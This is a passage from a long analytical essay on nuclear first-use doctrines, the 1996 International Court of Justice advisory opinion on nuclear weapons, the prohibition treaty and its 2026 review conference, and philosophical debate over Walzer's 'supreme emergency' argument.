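Russia's conditions have changed more than America's. In 1997 its government allowed first use only if the country's existence was under threat. Its 2000 doctrine loosened this condition, allowing first use in response to large-scale conventional aggression "in situations critical to the national security" of Russia, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine* recounts. By 2014 Russia had tightened the condition again, so that a conventional attack had to put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, explains that Russia kept this condition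 in its first public document devoted to nuclear deterrence, in 2020.

Russia's 2024 doctrine dropped the requirement that a conventional attack threaten the state's existence. The attack now has to create "a critical threat" to sovereignty "and (or) territorial integrity". The "or" matters because a country can lose a province without ceasing to exist. When Putin previewed the change that September, he spoke of a critical threat to "our sovereignty" (Liang and Mutalov, 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*), and the published version added territory.

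Russia also claims Ukrainian regions as its territory, so on a literal reading Ukraine could create a critical threat by retaking them. Podvig is unsure whether the new wording strengthens the case for nuclear use there, since most of the world, including Russia's supporters, doesn't recognise the annexations.

The revision broadened several other conditions:

- The conventional trigger now covers Belarus as well as Russia.
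- An attack with weapons of mass destruction on Russian forces or facilities abroad can now justify nuclear use.
- The warning of an attack that can justify use no longer has to be of ballistic missiles. It can be of a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border.
- Russia will treat aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in it or supports it.

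Russia's 2024 doctrine is more permissive than its predecessor, but that doesn't necessarily mean Putin is more willing to use nuclear weapons. Many American officials and analysts believed well before 2024 that Russia would use them to avoid losing a conventional war, regardless of its doctrine. If they were right, the revision brought Russia's public policy closer to its real one; otherwise, it may have been mainly a message to Ukraine's allies.

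### The Chinese and Indian pledges

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The promise has no exception for a chemical attack, an invasion or the loss of a war over Taiwan.

Sceptics doubt that China would keep its no-first-use pledge in every case. The pledge would be hardest to keep in a war in which American conventional missiles were destroying Chinese nuclear forces, because if China waited for a nuclear attack, it might have few weapons left to retaliate with. The US Department of Defense warned in 2022 that China's growing arsenal might allow it to adopt a strategy of limited first use. But a larger arsenal would also help China retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't show that China has adopted such a strategy. China also keeps very few of its warheads deployed,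 which is consistent with expecting to use them only in retaliation.

India pledged no first use after its nuclear tests of May 1998. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* (Tannenwald, 2021) recounts that a draft doctrine the next year criticised other nuclear powers for insisting on first use, even against non-nuclear states. One Indian commentator boasted that India's weapons, unlike those of most nuclear states, were not meant to deter chemical or biological attack. In 2003 India followed the American example and made deterring such attacks one of their purposes. Answering a chemical or biological attack with a nuclear weapon would be nuclear first use, so India's policy promises no first use only in most cases.

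Even India's promise now looks less firm. In 2019 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would keep the pledge "whichever government comes to power", but the same year his defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances. Tannenwald sees a drift away from the pledge. She noted in 2021 that India kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but it now has about a dozen deployed. India hasn't formally revised its doctrine. So few warheads could not disarm Pakistan, but having them deployed would make a quick launch easier.

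### Pakistan, France, Britain, North Korea and Israel

Pakistan rejects no first use because India has a much larger conventional army. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from General Khalid Kidwai, who long ran the organisation that manages the arsenal. In an interview with two Italian physicists, published in 2002, he named four: India conquers a large part of Pakistan, destroys a large part of its land or air forces, strangles its economy or destabilises it from within. The first two are what one would expect from a weaker state facing invasion, but the last two are much looser, and India could in principle cross them with a naval blockade or support for separatists. Tannenwald writes that Pakistan's military plans also provide for tactical nuclear weapons if Indian forces overrun its troops.

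France would use nuclear weapons to protect its vital interests, which its presidents have always declined to define in full. In February 2020 President Emmanuel Macron said that these interests had a European dimension. He also restated the old French idea of a final warning. If an aggressor misjudged French resolve, France might carry out one nuclear strike, which it would not repeat, to show that the nature of the conflict had changed. This is a plan for limited first use, although French officials prefer to describe it as restoring deterrence. In a March 2026 speech announcing a larger arsenal, Macron offered European allies a closer part in French deterrence but kept the decision to use the weapons for the French president alone.

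Britain's declared policy resembles the American one. Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of its NATO allies, and is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use them. It reserves the right to reconsider its assurance to non-nuclear states if chemical, biological or new technologies become a grave enough threat. In June 2025 the government decided to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, but it did not change the declared policy.

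North Korea's law of September 2022 is the most permissive of the published policies. It allows nuclear use after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, any attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, or a deadly attack on important strategic targets. North Korea may also act if it judges that any of these attacks is imminent. The law also allows use when operations require it to stop a war from spreading or dragging on and to take the initiative. A commander could find such a need in almost any serious war, so this clause makes the others nearly redundant.

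Israel has said since the 1960s that it will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Since it almost certainly built them decades ago, "introduce" must mean something like testing or announcing them. The statement contains no condition for use and no promise to anyone. Israel's neighbours have to infer when it would use the weapons from its history, which suggests that its leaders see them as a last resort.

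### Promises to states without nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, Britain and France gave matching assurances in April 1995, when they wanted NPT members to extend the treaty indefinitely. Each promised not to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member unless that member attacked it, its forces or its allies "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State". China's assurance had no such exception.

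Russia's joint-attack rule of 2024 resembles the 1995 exception but is looser, because "support" alone from a nuclear state is enough. The obvious case is Ukraine, which now fights with American, British and French arms. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine a promise similar to the 1995 one when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia can use the rule to argue that Ukraine has lost this protection, but only by calling Ukraine the aggressor in a war that began with a Russian invasion.

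The United States dropped the alliance exception in 2010, so its assurance covers even a non-nuclear state that fights alongside Russia or China. The remaining condition is compliance with non-proliferation obligations, and the American government decides for itself who complies. In 2010 officials made clear that they did not consider Iran covered. The condition gives states a reason to comply, but it also lets the United States withdraw protection from the countries most likely to need it.

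### Observable triggers, vague ones and who decides

Outsiders could check whether some triggers had occurred. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and satellites and radars can detect missile launches. Other triggers are harder to confirm than they look. Early-warning systems have raised false alarms, and radar can't show whether an approaching cruise missile has a nuclear warhead. After a suspected biological attack, a government might need weeks to establish whether the outbreak was natural and, if not, who was responsible.

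Russia's policy lists a massive air attack, including one by drones, among its conditions for nuclear use, but does not define how large an attack must be to count as massive. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, so it has arguably met the condition already. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the policy did not require it to, because the listed conditions only "enable the possibility" of nuclear use.

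The broadest triggers, such as "vital interests", "extreme circumstances" and a "critical threat", depend on judgement. Governments choose such words deliberately. The American policy of 2018 was to keep "some ambiguity regarding the precise circumstances" that might lead to a nuclear response, mainly about which attacks would bring one. Russia's policy is to keep adversaries uncertain about what its response would look like, specifically the "scale, time, and place" of nuclear use.

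In most nuclear-armed states, the head of state or government interprets these words. The American, Russian and French presidents and the British prime minister have sole authority over nuclear use. India's doctrine reserves the decision for civilian leaders. In Pakistan the prime minister chairs the body that decides, but the army dominates the programme, and a constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a new military commander for the strategic forces.

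The North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The automatic strike is meant to make killing Kim pointless, but officers who lost contact with him for some other reason might think they had to launch.

### The argument for ambiguity

Defenders of ambiguity argue that if the United States announced that it would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, an enemy could consider a devastating chemical, biological or conventional attack without fear of a nuclear reply. If the United States leaves its policy unclear, the enemy has to allow for a nuclear reply even when it is unlikely. The damage would be so great that even a small chance of it may be enough to deter the attack.

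The argument against no first use also concerns allies. The Department of Defense rejected the policy in 2022 because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage", and some allies were especially vulnerable to them. South Korea, for example, borders North Korea, which has chemical as well as nuclear weapons. An ally that stopped trusting American protection might build its own nuclear weapons, so a policy meant to reduce nuclear danger could increase the number of nuclear-armed states.

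This is a serious argument, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody can count the attacks that ambiguity has prevented, and conventional retaliation might have deterred the same attackers. Ambiguity also has drawbacks. An enemy who expects a first strike has a reason to launch its own weapons early. Other governments copy the practice, as India did in 2003, and each new exception makes it harder to tell them that nuclear weapons are only for responding to nuclear weapons.

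### The argument for no first use

Supporters of no first use think the option to use nuclear weapons first has very little value. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, first use invites retaliation that would probably outweigh any gain from the strike. Against a non-nuclear enemy, a country with strong conventional forces doesn't need it. Giving up the option could also make a crisis safer, because the other side would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Tannenwald adds that India's pledge makes the taboo part of its doctrine. India has also benefited from the pledge, which it used to present itself as a responsible power when it sought the nuclear deal it signed with the United States in 2008.

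The argument is much stronger for the United States, China or India than for Pakistan. A country that expects to lose a conventional war would be giving up what it sees as its best protection against invasion. NATO was in a similar position during the Cold War, when it faced a larger Soviet army.

The usual objection to a no-first-use pledge is that nobody can verify a promise about the future. The Soviet Union made such a pledge in 1982, but Warsaw Pact documents that came to light after the Cold War showed plans for early and heavy nuclear strikes. Russia abandoned the pledge in 1993. A pledge alone should therefore offer little reassurance. Keeping warheads away from missiles is better evidence, because other states can watch for changes and preparing a strike would take time.

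Biden's proposed sole-purpose declaration was a compromise. It would define what nuclear weapons are for without explicitly forbidding a first strike, so a government could still argue for striking an enemy that was about to launch. Advocates of no first use dislike this loophole, while some allies thought even this declaration went too far. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the declaration as a goal.

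Declared conditions can matter even if nobody can enforce them. Podvig argues that Russia's published conditions helped other governments to challenge its nuclear rhetoric in 2022, because nothing was threatening the existence of the Russian state. Under pressure, Russia declared that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation". Two years later, Putin approved a doctrine with broader conditions for nuclear use.

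## What international law forbids and what it leaves open

A state doesn't gain a legal right to use nuclear weapons by declaring when it would use them. Two bodies of law apply whatever weapon it chooses. The United Nations Charter governs when a state may use force, and allows it in self-defence against an armed attack. The law of armed conflict, also called humanitarian law, governs how both sides may fight, and includes the rules of discrimination and proportionality. The leading authority on how these laws apply to nuclear weapons is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The court is the UN's highest, but its advisory opinions don't bind states.

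### The question and the answers

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Some states urged the judges not to reply. They argued that the question was too abstract and that an answer might damage disarmament talks, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an official summary of the opinion. The judges decided by thirteen votes to one to answer, and reached six conclusions:

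| Conclusion | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No comprehensive and universal rule bans it as such | 11 to 3 |
| Any threat or use that breaks the Charter's rules on force is unlawful | Unanimous |
| Any threat or use must also comply with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally be unlawful, but the court cannot decide about extreme self-defence when a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote |
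| States must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and complete the negotiations | Unanimous |

### Why the judges found no outright ban

The lack of any authorisation did not make using nuclear weapons unlawful, because states don't need permission to use a weapon. A weapon is unlawful only if international law prohibits it, so the judges looked for a prohibition.

Some states argued that the old bans on poison and gas, in the Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, covered nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice replied that states had always understood these bans to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka disagreed, arguing that radiation is a poison. The majority's reading is more natural, because the bombs dropped on Japan released most of their energy as blast and heat.

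Newer treaties did not contain a general ban either. States had outlawed biological and chemical weapons through treaties written for that purpose, but had only restricted the testing, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons. In protocols to the treaties that made Latin America and the South Pacific nuclear-free zones, nuclear-armed states had promised not to use nuclear weapons there, but had reserved the right to use them in certain circumstances. The treaties' members had not objected.

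That left customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A customary rule needs a consistent practice and a belief among states that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Fifty years without nuclear use looked like a consistent practice, but states disagreed deeply about whether the law required it. The General Assembly had passed many resolutions calling nuclear use unlawful. The court treated them as signs of an emerging belief, but found that continued reliance on deterrence kept that belief from becoming law.

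Judge Shi Jiuyong of China objected that deterrence is a policy of a few powerful states and shouldn't affect what the law is. The court's American vice-president, Stephen Schwebel, replied in effect that these states included all the permanent members of the Security Council and had the support of many allies. He thought that repeating a resolution despite continuing opposition showed only how ineffective it was. On this narrow point Schwebel has the better argument, because custom rarely binds states that have openly rejected a rule from the start.

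### What "generally" unlawful means

The judges agreed that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, although most of it predates the weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States had all told the court the same. The principle of discrimination forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and a separate rule forbids causing soldiers needless suffering. The law of neutrality also protects countries outside the war, which fallout might reach. Given the power of nuclear weapons and the radiation they release, the court found their use "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements.

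Britain had argued that some uses of nuclear weapons could comply with the laws of war. A low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a thinly populated area, might kill few civilians. Other states answered that blast, heat and radiation are always indiscriminate. The court accepted neither position. It observed that no state defending small, "clean" strikes had said exactly what circumstances would justify one or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. But it also lacked the evidence to conclude that every strike would be illegal.

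The word "generally" leaves this uncertainty unresolved. It could mean that most uses are unlawful but a strike on a ship at sea might not be, even in an ordinary war. Or it could mean that every use is unlawful unless, perhaps, a state's survival is at stake. Judge Rosalyn Higgins of Britain complained that the meaning was unclear and that the court had not applied the rules systematically to show how it reached its conclusion. Her criticism is fair, since the opinion describes the rules and the weapons at length but never applies the rules to a specific strike.

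Schwebel thought that large nuclear attacks on cities, at one extreme, could not be lawful. At the other extreme, he considered tactical weapons used against discrete military targets far from civilians. He thought it might well be lawful, for example, to use a nuclear depth charge to destroy a submarine that was about to fire nuclear missiles.

### The seven-to-seven vote

The judges tied on a single paragraph, which said that nuclear use is generally unlawful but that the court could not decide whether it would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. A judge who rejected either claim had reason to vote against the whole paragraph, so the tie doesn't show that the judges split evenly over whether nuclear use could ever be lawful.

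Three of the seven who voted no, Weeramantry, Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone, had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists. They thought the paragraph too weak. Koroma agreed with its first claim except for the word "generally". Schwebel and Gilbert Guillaume of France also voted no, but Schwebel called that claim "not unreasonable", and Guillaume thought that nuclear weapons could be lawful only in extreme cases. Together with the seven who voted yes, these five bring to at least twelve, out of fourteen, the number of judges who accepted that nuclear use would be unlawful in most circumstances.

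They agreed much less about survival, as their separate statements show:

| View of nuclear use when a state's survival is at stake | Voted for the paragraph | Voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| It can be lawful in extreme cases | Fleischhauer | Guillaume, Schwebel |
| It is unlawful, or self-defence gives no exemption from humanitarian law | Bedjaoui, Ranjeva | Koroma, Weeramantry |
| The law is inconclusive | Vereshchetin | |
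| The court should have given a definite answer | | Higgins, Shahabuddeen |
| The court should not have taken the case | | Oda |
| No clear position in the United Nations summary | Ferrari Bravo, Herczegh, Shi | |

Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, the court's president, whose casting vote carried the paragraph, correctly denied that the vote followed geography. The judges' opinions followed it more closely. The three judges who defended a right to use nuclear weapons in extreme cases came from the United States and France, which have nuclear weapons, and Germany, an ally under American protection.

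### Can self-defence override the laws of war?

Carl-August Fleischhauer, the German judge, made the most careful case that using nuclear weapons can be lawful. He argued that humanitarian law and the right of self-defence have equal rank. A complete ban might leave a state facing destruction with no effective way to defend itself, but if self-defence always prevailed, humanitarian law would have no force. He therefore looked for a rule that gave weight to both, and concluded that a state could use nuclear weapons as a last resort after a nuclear, chemical or biological attack, or another attack that threatened its existence. The response would still have to be proportionate, and he thought that very few uses would qualify.

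Guillaume went further, holding that no rule can take away a state's natural right of self-defence and that states remain free to act where the law is unsettled. He therefore treated the court's silence on cases where a state's survival is at stake as permission. Bedjaoui disagreed, writing that the court had recorded a legal uncertainty, which gave no basis for recognising nuclear use as lawful.

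The International Court of Justice's reasoning also counts against Fleischhauer and Guillaume. Earlier in the opinion, the court held that force used in self-defence must "also meet the requirements of the law applicable in armed conflict". It added that an already unlawful weapon doesn't become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose. On this account, a state has to satisfy both the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict, so neither overrides the other.

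That arrangement makes sense because countries at war often believe that their survival is at stake, and humanitarian law would protect few people if it lapsed whenever they believed this. An exception for survival would also be hard to confine to nuclear weapons, since the same reasoning could excuse poison gas or the killing of prisoners. Koroma warned that such an exception would let the states most inclined to use nuclear weapons decide whether they were allowed to. These objections seem to me decisive against reading one into existing law, although the court stopped short of saying so.

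A state's survival can still matter within humanitarian law. Higgins argued that nuclear weapons do so much harm that only an enormous military advantage could make the civilian deaths proportionate. That advantage would have to be ensuring the state's survival or sparing its people vast suffering, and there could be no other way to destroy the target. Her argument does not require survival to override the law, but it applies only to attacks on military targets, so it could not justify destroying a city to make an invader stop.

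Even on the most generous reading, the court left open much less than most nuclear-armed states claim. A country can survive the loss of a province, a fleet or its foreign trade. Russia's condition of a critical threat to territorial integrity, the American "vital interests" and Pakistan's reported threshold of economic strangulation all cover such losses, but the court's general finding of unlawfulness still applies in those cases.

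### When a threat is unlawful

The Charter prohibits threats of force as well as force itself. The court held that if using force in a given case would be illegal "for whatever reason", threatening to use it is illegal too. No state, including those that defended deterrence, told the court that threatening an unlawful attack was lawful.

The court didn't accept some states' argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. It acknowledged that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible, but held that whether a deterrent policy is legal depends on the use a state has in mind. A threat to destroy an enemy's cities would be unlawful, but a threat to sink an invasion fleet might be lawful if Britain was right about strikes at sea.

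The test is hard to apply in practice because governments' threats rarely name a target. Schwebel's example was the American warning to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, which Iraqi leaders took as nuclear and may have deterred them from using chemical and biological weapons. He called it "not only eminently lawful but intensely desirable". But President Bush had already ruled out a nuclear response, so there was no planned strike whose legality anyone could assess. The warning's apparent usefulness helps explain why governments value such threats, but it doesn't make them lawful.

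### Belligerent reprisal

A belligerent reprisal is an act of war that would normally be unlawful, which a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. It differs from self-defence, which justifies fighting but not breaking the rules of fighting. It also differs from revenge, because its only permissible purpose is to bring the enemy back into compliance. The traditional conditions are strict:

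- The enemy has committed a serious violation.
- The state has warned the enemy and has no other effective way to stop the violations.
- The response is proportionate to the original violation.
- Senior political or military leaders take the decision.
- The reprisal ends when the enemy complies.

Some states told the court that a nuclear reprisal could be lawful. The judges declined to rule on this, and said only that proportionality would govern any right of reprisal. The doctrine matters most for attacks on cities, because a deliberate attack on civilians can't satisfy humanitarian law without it, while a nuclear reply against an isolated military base might.

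Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacking civilians in reprisal. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined it. Britain has, but reserved the right to take otherwise prohibited measures if an enemy deliberately attacks British civilians. It would first have to give a formal warning and make the decision at the highest level of government. France made a vaguer declaration about protecting its population. Both countries also hold that the protocol's new rules apply only to conventional weapons. Russia, China and North Korea joined without a comparable reservation on reprisals.

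It is still disputed whether customary law forbids such reprisals for everyone. In 2000 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that it does. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a large study that a customary ban had probably not yet formed, but that a continuing right to these reprisals was also hard to defend.

Scott Sagan and the legal scholar Allen Weiner applied the stricter view to American doctrine in 2021. The US government had announced in 2013 that its nuclear plans would follow the principles of discrimination and proportionality. Sagan and Weiner argued that this commitment makes it illegal to deliberately target civilians, even after an enemy has destroyed an American or allied city, and that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review wrongly implied otherwise. They also thought the United States must use conventional weapons,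 or the lowest-yield nuclear weapon that would work, against any legitimate target. Proportionality would still allow some nuclear strikes on military forces.

The claim about reprisals is the weak point in the argument, because the United States has never accepted the protocol's ban and the customary rule is uncertain. But even the older doctrine, which allows reprisals to stop violations, offers little support for destroying cities. If the enemy has already fired most of its weapons, there may be no violation left to stop. A strike meant to stop further attacks could also provoke them, and if its fallout reached a neutral country, it would harm people whose government had broken no law.

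### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. Its members promise never, under any circumstances, to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also promise not to help anyone else do so, and not to host another country's nuclear weapons. The treaty makes no exception for survival or reprisal, and states can't attach reservations to it. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and remains bound if it is at war when the year ends.

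A nuclear-armed state can join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons before it has disarmed. Under the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), an international authority would verify the "irreversible elimination" of its weapons programme. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty binds only its 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first Review Conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

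The treaty therefore hasn't supplied the universal ban that the court could not find in 1996. Its supporters hope it will help create a customary rule, but the United States, Britain and France declared in 2017 that they would never accept that it had done so. The treaty could have a greater practical effect on their allies, because a country that joined could no longer host American bombs or encourage the United States to threaten nuclear use on its behalf.

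The members have taken a harder line on threats than the court did, since under the court's test a threat is lawful if the use it envisages would be lawful. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, they condemned all nuclear threats, "whether they be explicit or implicit and irrespective of the circumstances", as Wilkins reported for Common Dreams. Their declaration of March 2025, quoted in Acheson's *Disarming Deterrence to Save the World* (2025), condemned "any rhetoric or actions that undermine the global taboo".

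The Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with 46 other states observing. The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). In the declaration, they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also expressed alarm at talk that could normalise the spread of nuclear weapons, and urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as they add artificial intelligence to command and warning systems.

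Under the most concrete decision, a voluntary programme managed by the UN will match communities harmed by nuclear use and testing with governments and organisations that offer help. The members put off creating a trust fund, so the programme has no assured long-term funding. *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026) also reports a work plan for recruiting more members. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference had already influenced nuclear powers, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law. Both concern damage from past tests, and neither government has changed its policy on using the weapons.

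## The argument from national survival

Nearly twenty years before the International Court of Justice left the question of state survival open, Michael Walzer answered a wider moral one in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977): may a country deliberately kill enemy civilians if it will otherwise be destroyed? His argument that it may in a supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Winston Churchill, runs roughly as follows:

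1. The rules of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, and the prospect of losing does not normally change that.
2. Defeat is close.
3. This defeat would be a catastrophe of a different kind from losing territory, money or prestige, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people.
4. Nothing else offers a reasonable chance of preventing it.
5. Leaders may sacrifice themselves for a moral rule, but they may not sacrifice the people they govern.

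Walzer therefore thinks leaders may attack civilians to prevent the catastrophe. In his view, the victims keep their rights but the leaders override them, and the leaders remain guilty of a crime even though they were right to commit it. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, notes that Walzer approved of Britain's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, who ran its bombing campaign.

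The last premise is the hardest to defend, because someone facing murder may not kill a bystander to survive. Walzer considered whether a nation may do so because more lives are at stake, but that would give large nations more rights than small ones. He settled on the thought that people can live in a world where individuals are murdered, but a world where entire peoples are massacred is "literally unbearable". Reiner (2017) notes in *'Supreme Emergencies', ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* that many critics object to valuing communities above individuals in this way. According to *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, domestic law also sometimes requires a threatened person to give way, but it is unclear whether international law requires the same of a state.

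### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's example of a justified attack on civilians is the British bombing of German cities from late 1940. Germany had conquered France, and British bombers could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The smallest target they could reliably hit was a fairly large city. Walzer thought Nazi rule over Europe would be so terrible, and seemed so close, that the British government could "wager" the certain crime of killing civilians against it.

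He thought this justification had lapsed by the summer of 1942. By then the United States had entered the war and the Soviet Union was inflicting enormous losses on Germany, and Churchill himself said that July that other ways of winning had opened up. Most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that summer. The philosopher John Rawls set a similar limit. Bass (2020) reports in *Just and Unjust Proliferation* that Rawls dated the end of the emergency to autumn 1941, when the Soviet Union withstood the German invasion, or perhaps to Stalingrad in 1943.

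Neither man thought the exception covered Hiroshima. Japan could no longer win, and the United States itself would have caused the slaughter that Stimson hoped to prevent, by invading and firebombing Japan to obtain unconditional surrender. Walzer argued that the Americans owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first.

The fourth premise is weak even in the British case. Bellamy points out that Germany's failure to win control of the air averted the danger in 1940, and that bombing cities would have done little to stop an invading army. German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944, despite the bombing. Bellamy also traces the lack of alternatives to choices the Royal Air Force had made long before. Its first chief, Hugh Trenchard, had favoured attacks on the enemy's population since the end of the First World War, while another officer, John Slessor, had argued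 for hitting supply lines and supporting the army.

A defender can reply that Churchill had to fight with the air force he inherited. That may excuse Churchill, but it moves the blame to the people who left him so few options. Similarly, if a government relies on nuclear weapons instead of paying for conventional defences, a later government may one day say truthfully that it has no other means of defending itself.

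### Deterrence as a permanent emergency

When Walzer wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union were threatening each other's cities. He thought it immoral to threaten to kill millions of civilians, even if nobody carried out the threat, just as it would be immoral for the police to deter murderers by threatening to kill their families. The theologian Paul Ramsey had compared deterrence to tying a baby to the front bumper of every car to make people drive carefully. Walzer thought this comparison missed that people tolerate deterrence because the civilians under nuclear threat lead normal lives, whereas the babies would suffer terribly.

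Ramsey looked for a form of deterrence without immoral threats. In his proposal, the United States would aim only at military targets, and the unavoidable civilian deaths around them would be frightening enough to deter an attack. Walzer answered that a government can't disclaim responsibility for deaths on which its strategy depends.

Walzer nonetheless accepted deterrence, because a country without it would be helpless against an enemy willing to use the bomb. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", he wrote, adding that states must take risks to escape it. But he called nuclear war itself "morally unacceptable". If deterrence failed, destroying the enemy's cities would save nobody. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), likewise argues that retaliating after a nuclear attack would not even serve a country's own interests.

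The two positions are consistent, because a threat can prevent a war, while carrying it out after the war has begun prevents nothing. But the combination is unstable, because deterrence depends on officers who are ready to fire, and Walzer condemns that readiness. If everyone knew that the leaders would refuse to fire, the threat would not deter anyone. The diplomat George Kennan said he would not want to retaliate against cities even after millions of Americans had been killed or injured. Walzer called this humane but thought that people should probably whisper it.

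Treating the emergency as permanent also drops the requirement that the danger be imminent, and it lets the risk of nuclear war accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that relying on deterrence carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. The risk is about 2 per cent over two years, the length of Walzer's British emergency, and about 55 per cent over eighty years. A gamble that is reasonable for a short emergency may therefore be unreasonable as a permanent policy.

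Bass thinks states can abuse the argument by building weapons before any emergency exists and by keeping them after it has passed. In his view, almost none of today's nuclear stand-offs would qualify. Israel comes closest, because of Arab and Iranian threats to destroy it, but even Israel would have to show that it had tried every reasonable alternative, including a diplomatic settlement. Bass is judging whether states may have the weapons, and the case for firing them would have to be stronger.

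Walzer's main reasons for condemning nuclear use are that it would be futile, kill too many people and probably escalate. These reasons are much weaker when the enemy has no nuclear weapons. In a footnote, Walzer discusses C. P. Snow's novel *The New Men*, in which most of the atomic scientists oppose using the bomb but would drop it if there were no other way to avoid losing the war against Hitler. He says this is the view he has been defending. His theory is therefore a good case against nuclear war between nuclear powers, but it doesn't support an absolute ban on nuclear use.

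### Excuse or justification?

The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend accepts that countries in a supreme emergency will attack civilians, but he denies that they are right to. In his example, someone who is about to be murdered grabs a bystander as a shield. We might forgive this as the act of a terrified animal, but we would not call it permissible. Orend thinks that a nation facing massacre is in the same position. Everything it can do is wrong, but extreme duress may excuse what it does. This view avoids Walzer's claim that leaders can be right to do wrong.

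Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments don't decide like terrified animals. Churchill and his advisers discussed the bombing of Germany in committees, with time to weigh the alternatives, and colleagues would send a panicking minister out of the room. This is convincing for the British case, but a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles is closer to Orend's victim. Even then, officials have usually written the attack options years in advance, and they can't use panic as an excuse.

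If nuclear use in an emergency could be justified, rather than merely excused, a government could plan for it openly, train people to do it and ask allies to help. An excuse applies only afterwards, to people who acted under pressure. Orend's view may therefore lead us to judge a desperate leader less harshly, but it can't support a declared policy of using nuclear weapons to survive.

### How bad must the defeat be?

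Primoratz finds several thresholds in Walzer's writing, ranging from a threat to morality itself down to a threat to "the survival and freedom of a political community". He rejects the highest as unintelligible, because people went on making moral choices even in Nazi and Soviet camps. He thinks the lowest is far too loose, because a state can lose its independence without its people dying, and some states don't deserve to survive.

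He would allow attacks on civilians only to prevent a "moral disaster", by which he means the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. He excludes enslavement because those who survive it can hope for freedom. He also rejects Walzer's wager because it gambles with the lives of innocent people. Even in a desperate situation, he argues, a government must have very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will.

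The philosopher Henry Shue, as Bass reports, would count only a threat of national extermination or enslavement. He regards Nazi Germany as close to a unique case and denies that bombing German cities helped to win the war. These writers give different answers about what kind of defeat could count as an emergency:

| What defeat would bring | Walzer | Shue | Primoratz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a province | No | No | No |
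| Loss of independence, without mass killing | Unclear | No | No |
| Enslavement of the people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expulsion of the people from their land | Probably | Not on his list | Yes |
| Extermination of the people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

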